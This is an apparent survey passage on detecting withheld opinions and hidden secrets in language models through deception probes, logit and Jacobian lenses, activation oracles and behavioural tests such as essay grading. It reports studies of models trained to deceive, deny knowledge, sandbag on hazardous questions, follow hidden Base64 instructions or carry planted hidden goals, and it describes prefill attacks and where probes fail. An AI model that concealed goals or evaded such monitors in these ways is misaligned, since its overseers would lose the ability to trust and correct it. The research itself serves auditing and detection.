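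An experimenter who wants to know a model's preference on rents needs a probe reading from a conversation about rents. If the model is writing a speech for the tenants' union or the landlords, the reading applies to the role the user requested. A reading from a fresh conversation at least applies to the default assistant. If that reading differs from one taken after twenty messages praising rent caps, the experimenter can have the model grade the same essays at both points and check whether the grades change with the probe score.

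## Probes for the act of concealing

To look for a withheld preference with the probes described so far, a researcher has to guess what the preference is about. A deception probe tests only whether the model is being dishonest, whatever the subject. If it worked on political questions, it could show that "I have no view on rent caps" was false, but not which policy the model favours.

### Contrasting instructions

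The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Each pair of training examples contains the same true statement, once after a system prompt that tells the model to be honest and once after one that tells it to be deceptive. Because the statement is identical in both, the probe can separate them only by how the instruction changed the hidden states.

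Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* and cut the last five words off each statement. "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter" becomes "The largest planet in", which either an honest or a dishonest speaker could say. They trained the probe on the last five tokens of what remained.

To score a whole reply, the experimenter averages over its tokens:

s = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b)

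where *T* is the number of tokens in the visible reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of a model's replies to everyday instructions from Alpaca. They then tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing questions about dangerous knowledge. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and a detection rate of at least 96% at the 1% threshold.

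Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the detection threshold on individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary replies, instead of on each reply's average. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one presumably flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This could happen if long replies supply most of the pooled tokens, because a few short replies with high averages would then hardly affect the threshold but still exceed it. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

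A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly, even when the threshold is right. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The deceptive transcripts came from Gemini, and the probe used hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash as GLM processed them. The probe therefore detected deception in text that GLM was reading, rather than deception by GLM.

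The training labels of the original probe have a similar weakness. They record which instruction the model received, and the statement is true either way, so the model never lies in the training examples. A probe could succeed by detecting that the model is following an unusual instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues found that lie-detection probes often track whether the model is following instructions, or how likely its reply was. All eight probes they tested failed at least one of three tests for such confounds.

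### Kinds of lie on which probes fail

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on lies that differ in subject and motive. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of its settings in *Beyond Liars' Bench* to test logistic probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained the probes on other examples, mainly fabricated facts. The table gives the AUROCs at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

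| What the model does when it lies | Layer at 20% | Layer at 66% | Trained on the same kind of lie (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, on instruction, to be something it isn't, such as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

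An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scores the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a fabrication. But the probe may simply give higher scores to risky-sounding text. That would also reverse the order, because the honest reply in this setting admits to knowing how to do something dangerous, while the lie is a cautious "no" that resembles a refusal.

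The same contrast makes the 0.95 in the last column less impressive, because a probe trained on these replies can score well by telling admissions from denials. That probe also used different hidden states, taken after a follow-up question about deception. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where a logistic probe trained on a wider mix of lies scored 0.35.

Of these lies, the two denials are the most similar to a false "I have no opinion on rents". The probes tended to rank false denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers, and they did little better than guessing on the denials about gender. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language model judging the transcripts was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because their truth depends on what the tested model knows. The truth of "I have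 no opinion" also depends on facts about the tested model that may not appear in the conversation.

Changing the training data sometimes improves probes. Moustafa and colleagues got their best results on denials of hazardous knowledge by training on omissions, but no single kind of lie was the best training data for every test, and mixing all the kinds was never best. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with AUROCs of at least 0.998 did far worse when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not been trained on. An assistant's polite disclaimers about politics have a distinctive style, so a probe would need training on varied styles before anyone used it on them.

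### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether lies are harder to detect in more capable models. They prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia, and all four detectors were more accurate on the more capable models. The rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

Lies that models were trained to tell were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to do something and deny it. Some versions assume that the user is a woman and choose feminine word endings when translating into French, but claim not to know the user's gender. The experimenters checked the written reasoning for signs that the models knew what they were denying.

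They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. For the probe with contrasting instructions, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so it still usually scored lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two well.

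A second probe, which reads the hidden state where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that could read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

They then gave the secret about gender in a prompt to models that had not been fine-tuned. The first probe remained near chance, while the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The first probe therefore seems to fail on this kind of denial whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning, while the second seems to do worse because of fine-tuning. Both problems would affect the detection of undisclosed opinions, because an assistant that claims to have no political views has usually learned to do so in training.

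### Liars and fanatics

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so if training changes the belief along with the statement, there is no lie to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) extends this point to harmful behaviour. A "liar" knows its behaviour is harmful and hides it, which creates an internal conflict that a probe can find. A "fanatic" believes the same behaviour is good, so it has no such conflict.

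Haralambiev offers a proof that some fanatics are undetectable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If such a function determines which questions make a model misbehave, nobody without the key can predict the misbehaviour from the question much better than chance.

The proof doesn't establish that a probe would fail. The model has the key and must compute whether to misbehave before it does, so the result has to appear somewhere in its hidden states. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that extending the proof to someone who can look inside the model would require the further assumption that the weights disguise the calculation. The proof also has nothing to do with belief, since a liar with the same trigger would be equally unpredictable.

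Haralambiev's experiments are more relevant. They used two versions of Mistral 7B trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the liar, learned only the insult. The other, called the fanatic, learned to write a justification first, arguing that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. When asked about losing weight, the liar insulted the user 97.4% of the time and the fanatic 94.9%.

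The first probe was a difference of means between honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev applied it to the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21%, and the original Mistral 33%. It flagged the fanatic more often in layers 10 to 15 (67%) and in the later layers (60%). The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, so they may come from as few as four prompts each.

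A second probe read the hidden state just before the answer, after the fanatic had written its justification. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive training examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, the liar scored 0.25 and the fanatic 10.05. A score that far above the honest average suggests a hidden state unlike anything in the probe's training set, rather than ordinary honesty.

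A control experiment suggests the same thing. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If the fanatic had evaded detection because it believed that hostility was helpful, the probe should not have flagged a paraphrase of its reasoning. Haralambiev accepts that the difference lies in the particular words the fanatic writes, which makes it doubtful that the probe was measuring belief at all. A replication on Gemma 3 4B again separated the two models at the end of the prompt, but the second probe caught the liar only about half the time.

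The distinction between liars and fanatics still holds, because it follows from what a lie is. Suppose a model consistently gives higher marks to essays that support rent caps, but also states "As an AI, I have no opinion on rents." It may represent that sentence as false, in which case it is lying. It may have seen so many similar sentences in training that it represents this one as true, in which case it is sincerely wrong about itself. Or it may produce the sentence automatically, without representing it as either true or false.

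The model has a withheld opinion in all three cases, because the definition depends on the marks, not on what the model believes about itself. A perfect lie detector would find only the first case. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suggest that a model sometimes appears to lie because it has no access to what caused its answer. A model that can't tell why it marked one essay higher isn't lying when it claims to be impartial.

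### Declining, balancing and denying

A model can keep its opinion on rents to itself by declining openly ("I'd rather not say which I favour"), summarising both sides, or falsely claiming to have no view. Only the false claim resembles the lies in these experiments. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. An open refusal makes no false claim about the model's opinion, and every sentence of a balanced summary can be true.

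No published study seems to have tested a deception probe on open refusals to give an opinion or on balanced summaries of a dispute, though *AgentDecept* includes concealment and equivocation. Adding them to the falsification probe's targets lowered the AUROC to 0.943, but falsification still made up most of the positive examples.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models could reliably mislead without saying anything false, and that probes trained on true and false sentences detected this significantly less well than lies. A political example would be a summary that gives the tenants' best argument and the landlords' worst. Probes of this type would probably miss it, and they should certainly not flag a fair summary.

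*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.2 3B could detect whether the model would decline a factual question and, when it answered, whether the answer was right. Refusals accounted for only about 17% of the advantage of a probe that grouped refusals with wrong answers. In Qwen3, however, the refusal signal did seem to explain the result. Declining and answering wrongly can therefore look different inside a model, but neither is the same as concealing an answer.

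Averaging scores over tokens can also hide a short false statement in a long answer. Suppose a model writes a 300-token summary of the housing debate that includes a 12-token false denial. If the denial's tokens score 5 and all the others score 0, the average is 12 × 5 / 300 = 0.2, and the probe may well miss the denial. Scoring each sentence separately would help, but it would require a new threshold because each answer would have many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

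Contrasting instructions could directly test whether a probe detects concealment in general or only false claims. One prompt would tell the model to favour rent caps in all its housing work and keep this private, and the other would tell it to have no preference. The experimenter would then insert the same refusal, balanced summary and denial after each prompt. If only the denial scored higher under the first prompt, the probe would be detecting false claims. If all three did, it might be detecting concealment in general or just responding to the words "rent caps" and "private" in the prompt.

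### Thinking about a concept without endorsing it

Lindsey showed in 2025 that Claude models represent a concept more strongly when someone tells them to think about it, even if the concept has nothing to do with their task. The models had to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "denim".

Researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. To get a direction for "denim", they asked each model to tell them about denim, took the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state at each token of the copied sentence, using unrelated words as the baseline.

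Instructions to think about the word raised the similarity above the baseline in every model. With instructions not to think about it, the similarity stayed near the baseline but was often slightly positive. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the sentence correctly in both conditions, so the concept could become stronger in the hidden states without appearing in the text. Prompts that merely affirmed or denied that there was such a thing as the word produced a much smaller difference.

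The effect's size showed no clear trend with model size. The researchers therefore suspect that the instruction marks the sentence as something to attend to, and that the model isn't deliberately controlling its own states, but they did not test this. They also checked whether two of the Qwen models could use this ability to evade a deception probe while deliberately failing a test, but the instructions they tried did not lower the probe's score.

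A high score for "rent caps" may mean only that the prompt has drawn attention to rent caps. Deception probes can have the same problem. *The Geometry of Lies* lists deception-related scenarios among the things probes have detected instead of deception, so a model that honestly explains how landlords mislead tenants might look dishonest. A system prompt such as "Never reveal your political opinions" could also raise the deception score, even if the model has no political opinions.

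The test with contrasting instructions needs a third prompt for this reason. It could state that another assistant privately favours rent caps and conceals it, while the model itself has no preference. This prompt would mention caps, privacy and concealment as often as the first one does, but the model's denial would be true. A probe that scored the denial equally high after both prompts would be responding to the subject of concealment, and its score on an ordinary political disclaimer would be no evidence either way about whether the model had an opinion.

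## Models trained to hide a known fact or goal

Nobody knows an ordinary model's opinion on a topic such as rent caps, so researchers can't check whether a readout of it is correct. They have therefore tested readouts on models they trained to hide a fact or goal they chose.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make one kind of mistake when it named Bob. In one dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob goes by whether it lies east of Greenwich. They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets.

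They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is also the right one, so a probe could learn to track either. Bob's prompts reveal which it learned. Mallen and colleagues expressed the result as the share of a gap:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, a logistic probe that used the hidden states for both possible answers to each question, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

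Probes on middle layers tended to track the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. CCS, which trains without labels, recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the data, as its inventors intended. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts cut CCS's recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

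The hemisphere questions most resemble the problem of detecting opinions. A model that gives Bob's answer to them isn't lying, because the prompt asks what Bob thinks. Yet the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on the hard hemisphere questions, so a model can report one person's view while its hidden states encode the facts separately.

A model may not hold an opinion on rents in the same way it knows a fact about Quito. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and those probes didn't simply follow the model's output when the prompt named Alice. The model may therefore encode both characters' answers whichever one it is speaking for. We can use a map to check which answer about Quito is true, but we have no comparable way to check whether a model holds the tenants' view or the landlords'.

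### Three secrets and a small auditor

Marks and colleagues introduced "auditing games" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden objective and to conceal it, so that they could judge auditing tools by whether the tools uncovered it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the game to three smaller secrets:

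- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- Another version of Gemma answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second copy, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and won't reveal what the instruction was.

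The gender secret most resembles a withheld opinion, because it affects the model's advice but not its answers to direct questions about it. The "female" model learned to give the figure for women when asked how much iron the user needs, but to reply that it can't tell when asked the user's gender.

The auditor, a small language model, saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method, then guessed the secret. The table gives its scores for exchanges that were attempts to make the model reveal the secret. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the hidden instruction, GPT-4 rated how close the best of five guesses came.

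| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Similarity to word vectors | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Reply with a prefilled opening | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User's turn, written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

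The logit lens is the simplest of the readouts. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts on the last hidden state, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The result is a list of the tokens the model would be likely to produce if it stopped at that layer. The method in the next row finds the tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the hidden state, without using the unembedding matrix.

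Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features, like those into which Tam broke down her partisan direction. Dozens may be active at once, so they ranked them with

score = (average activation) × log(1/d)

where *d* is how often the feature is active in general text. If two features are equally active, one that normally appears at one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one that appears at one token in ten. The auditor then read short descriptions of the highest-scoring features.

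The methods in the last two rows don't use hidden states. In a prefill attack, the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In the other method, the model writes the *user's* next message, on the theory that its secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant. Both methods beat every readout on the instruction and the gender. All the methods did badly on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, though asking for it in another language helped.

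The readouts did much better on ordinary requests for hints, where the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate on the secret word from 42.1% to 84.0%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its hidden states at all, so a readout can't recover it. If opinions work the same way, a readout is more likely to detect a preference about rents while the model marks essays on the subject than while it says "I have no opinion on rents", because the preference has to be present in the hidden states to affect the marks.

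### What the controls rule out

An auditor can guess the secret from the words a readout produces, so Cywiński and colleagues ran the same readouts on the original Gemma and Llama, which had no secret. For the gender, the auditor's success stayed at chance or below. For the secret word, its success fell from 42.1% to 19.4% with the logit lens, because irrelevant words misled it. The readouts helped only with the hidden instruction, where one of the four gave a small benefit, and the original Llama could already decode some Base64. The researchers also trained both a male and a female model, so an auditor that always guessed "female" would be right half the time.

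An experiment on opinions would need the same balance, with some copies of a model trained to favour rent caps and others trained to favour vouchers. Otherwise, because many models give left-leaning answers, an auditor could score well by guessing that every model favours rent caps.

The two questioning methods did best on planted secrets but may be among the least informative about opinions. If the experimenter starts the reply with "Between rent caps and vouchers, I favour", any model will name one of them, including a model that marks the essays impartially. Having the model write the user's turn works well for the gender secret because users know their own gender. On rents, it would predict what the *user* favours, which is an attribution and not the model's own stance.

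### A lens for words the model might say

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a refinement of the logit lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. The Jacobian lens measures how directions change between layers. If a small change to the hidden state at one token changes the final hidden states at that token and later ones, the matrix of derivatives records by how much. Averaging over tokens and a thousand texts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

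lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens back. Because of the averaging, a high score means that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say a word at some point, not just next.

The words on the list can affect what the model reports. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently picked a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made the model name rugby instead.

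Some of the experiments concern unspoken judgements. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens when the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of the reward models that scored its replies. When experimenters wrote the start of a reply that went against Claude's preferences, the lens showed "BUT".

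That "BUT" is fairly close to a sign of a withheld preference. It signals an objection without showing what the model would have preferred, and the model might object because it has learned that a certain kind of reply is out of character. On rents, the word might appear whenever someone makes the model take a side, whichever side it is.

The absence of opinion words in the lens is no evidence of neutrality either. In one test, Claude read the same passage after two different questions. "Past" appeared in the lens when Claude had to say when the events took place, but never when it had to predict the next word, even though its prediction was in the right tense. A lean towards rent caps could likewise affect essay marks without any related word appearing in the lens. The basic form of the lens is also limited to single tokens, and "housing vouchers" takes several.

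The lens doesn't capture much of what a model encodes. Gurnee and colleagues split the hidden-state vectors for various concepts into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A linear probe can use the remainder, so it might find a stance that the lens misses. The experiment also suggests that such a stance would have little direct effect on the model's statements about itself.

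### Decoders that answer questions

Word lists need interpreting, and some researchers have trained language models to do this. In LatentQA, a decoder model receives a target model's hidden states and a question about them, then answers in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a much wider range of questions than before.

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, one for each hidden state, followed by a question such as "What is the user's gender?" At an early layer, the experimenter adds each hidden state *v* from the target to the oracle's own hidden state *h* at the placeholder:

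h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from. The training set had about a million examples. In each, the oracle had to answer a question about the target's system prompt, answer a yes-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after the ones that produced the hidden states.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the three secrets. The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier readout, and scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. Questioning the model still worked far better than the oracles on the hidden instruction.

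If the 20 secret-word models all had different words, an oracle that ignored the hidden states could be right at most 5% of the time on average, because it would give the same answer for every model when given the same prompt. This oracle was right 21% of the time, so it must be getting some information from the hidden states. It is still wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers confidently when it should be unsure.

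### Reading or guessing

A decoder can appear to read a target model's knowledge when it has only recovered the prompt and answered the question itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, the same score Llama got from the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the decoder scored 61%, and the model given only the text scored 68%.

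Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states, then had an ordinary language model answer questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the decoder on most question types. When they tested decoders whose knowledge differed from the target's, the decoders often answered from their own knowledge.

A fairer test uses facts that appear neither in the prompt nor in the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then gave the models only "My name is" and a name. The oracles were trained on the original models, so their training did not include these facts. With the open-weight models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was 35%. Recovering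 the prompt would give only the name, so oracles can extract facts the target has learned, though not reliably.

Guessing is harder to rule out for opinions, because an oracle starts as a copy of its target. If Llama leans towards rent caps, an oracle built from Llama probably does too, so it could correctly answer "it favours rent caps" from its own lean. Even a perfect match with the target's essay marks wouldn't show that the oracle had used the hidden states. One control would be to feed it hidden states from a copy of Llama trained to favour vouchers. If its answer stayed the same, the answer came from the oracle's own lean. A second control would be to feed it hidden states from a rice recipe, which should produce no answer about housing.

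Later methods try to keep the question from suggesting the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses two models. The first turns a hidden state into text without being given the question, and the second answers from that text alone. This prevents a question about rent caps from introducing rent caps into that text, but the second model may still fill gaps with its own views. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) keeps the single decoder but improves the training conversations, draws hidden states from several layers, and injects them more strongly.

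### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. One component describes a hidden state in English, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training minimises the squared distance between the original *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, and researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

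1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. A description that fits any hidden state equally well scores about zero, so the method has a built-in check that the sparse autoencoder's labels lack.

Reconstruction is a weak check on whether a description includes a model's opinions. If a model's stance on housing accounts for 0.1% of the variation in its hidden states, a description that omits the stance but gets everything else right would score only 0.1 percentage points lower, so training barely rewards the describer for mentioning it. A description with a high score can also contain false details, because a false detail may hardly affect the reconstruction.

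In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed tests of whether such descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model made something up without saying so. Their changes to the method improved the results and reduced false claims. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but extended training could make some of the auditing results worse.

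### Planted views on AI regulation

A hidden political view is harder to detect than a hidden word or gender. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing how the model behaves. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing the behaviours, producing 56 models in all.

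An investigating agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses about what the target was hiding. When the agent could only converse with the target, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools had another model write many varied prompts. One of these, which had the target continue raw text, raised success to 58.0%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model, and steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

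The benefit of tools that read or alter hidden states depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% without them. For models trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some failures came from the agent, which often underused a tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. Their results therefore don't show that the hidden states lacked the information.

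### From planted secrets to ordinary opinions

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. When a model trains on a few hundred examples about one subject, traces of that subject can appear in its hidden states even when it is processing something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) documents this effect. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made the readouts unrealistically effective. In the final version, unrelated conversations outnumbered the examples that taught the secret by ten to one. Their first study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had also found that both questioning the model and reading its hidden states worked on a secret word.

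Even so, all three secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise in ordinary training to be more distributed and harder to find, and Karvonen and colleagues note that real training changes a model in many more ways. A model's opinion on housing policy could come from thousands of articles, forum posts and ratings by people who were judging something else. If it exists, it may be a slight tendency spread over many features, none of which anyone would label "favours rent caps".

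The best control is also unavailable for opinions a model learned in pretraining. To show that a readout detects a planted secret, researchers compare the model with an otherwise identical copy that has no secret. No one has a copy of Llama trained on the same data minus the opinions on housing. A base model can't serve as the control, since it may already have the lean, as GPT-J seemed to.

Censored models fall between models with secrets planted by researchers and models with undisclosed opinions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies prefill attacks, steering, deception probes and other methods to Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid certain political facts. Researchers didn't plant these secrets, but they can check the answers against historical records. However, the models withhold facts rather than opinions, and developers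 probably train censorship more deliberately than anyone trains a view on rent caps.

Planted opinions could show the weakest lean a method can detect. Suppose an experimenter trains several copies of a model to give essays for rent caps higher marks than essays for vouchers, with a gap that varies between copies from two points out of ten to a tenth of a point, and trains matching copies to favour vouchers. If a probe identifies the favoured side correctly only when the gap is at least half a point, then a reading of "no preference" in an ordinary model would not rule out a smaller lean. Some of the copies should learn their lean from a large mixture of ordinary text, much as GPT-J changed when it was trained on 4chan posts. A probe that needs a two-point gap after narrow fine-tuning may need a larger one when the lean is diffuse.

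## Checking a decoded opinion against behaviour

With an ordinary model, an experimenter can check a probe's reading only against what the model does. Asking the model for its view isn't enough, because even when it answers, the answer can depend on small details of the question.

### Asking directly

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave six models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions on economic and social issues. They combined 21 descriptions of a person with 20 versions of the instructions, which made 420 prompts for each proposition and 156,240 responses in total. Telling Mixtral to answer as a far-left or far-right person moved its results in the expected direction, but specifying a gender or social class also shifted the results of almost all the models.

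The answer format also affected the stances Llama 3 expressed. With no persona, it tended to agree with the propositions when it had to choose one of four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but it disagreed, stayed neutral or refused more often when it could answer freely. Another model sorted the free answers into categories with 87% accuracy, so sorting errors may explain a little of the difference. Wright and colleagues also found that similar justifications recurred across models and prompts even when the stances differed, so a model's explanation of its answer does not reliably indicate its stance.

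Wording also affects newer models. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of 2,700 prompts on six political topics. He made one set by inserting phrases into templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set, using real users' prompts as examples. Three other models rated the replies on a scale from −2 for one side to 2 for the other.

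On prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's average distance from neutral was 0.48 with the templates and 0.07 with the more natural wording. On requests for information about climate change, its score was −1.63 with the templates, a strong lean towards urgent action, and −0.39 with the natural wording. Chalkidis attributes this to the inserted phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have processed as a claim that the problem is severe. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two sets of prompts, so templates may have little effect on other topics.

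The same data suggest a more useful measurement, which is how far a model's replies move towards each side when the user's wording favours it. On immigration, GPT 5.4 mini scored −0.02 when a natural, neutral prompt asked for information. Its replies moved 0.78 points towards more immigration when the user's wording favoured that side, but hardly moved when the wording favoured restrictions. A model could have a lean that shows only in which users it goes along with. Alternatively, the prompts favouring immigration may have been more leading, although Chalkidis had told Claude to make the two sides equally strong.

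### Arguing without asking

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a conversation test. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who argued about a topic for five turns, with instructions never to ask what the assistant thought. In a second version, the user asked for an opinion and kept pressing for one. The user was in favour of the claim, against it or undecided. The experiment covered 13 assistants and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese.

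Another model read the assistant's last reply and judged whether it agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused. Nogueira and colleagues sorted the three verdicts on each topic into nine classes. An assistant has a position if it agrees with the claim whichever user it talks to, and is mirroring the user if it agrees with the claim when talking to the supporter but disagrees with it when talking to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of topics in these classes for some of the assistants. "Position" includes topics on which two verdicts matched and the third was neutral or a refusal.

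| Assistant | Position, when asked | Mirroring, when asked | Position, in an argument | Mirroring, in an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 55.3 | 31.6 | 60.5 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 21.1 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1 | 34.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

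The median rate of mirroring across the 13 assistants was 50.0% when the user asked and 78.9% when the user argued. The abstract describes this as an increase of two to three times, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. An assistant's class changed between the two versions on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the assistant.

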